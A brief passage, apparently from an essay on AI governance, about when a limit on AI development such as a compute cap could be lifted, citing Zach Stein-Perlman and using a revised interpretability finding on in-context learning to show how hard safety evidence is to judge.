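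Any such limit also needs a rule for when to lift it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who would rather cap computing power, doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to continue. Such evidence is hard to judge. In 2022, for example, the explanation of in-context learning might well have counted as a milestone in understanding, but three years later Yin and Steinhardt found that other components were mostly responsible for in-context learning in large models.
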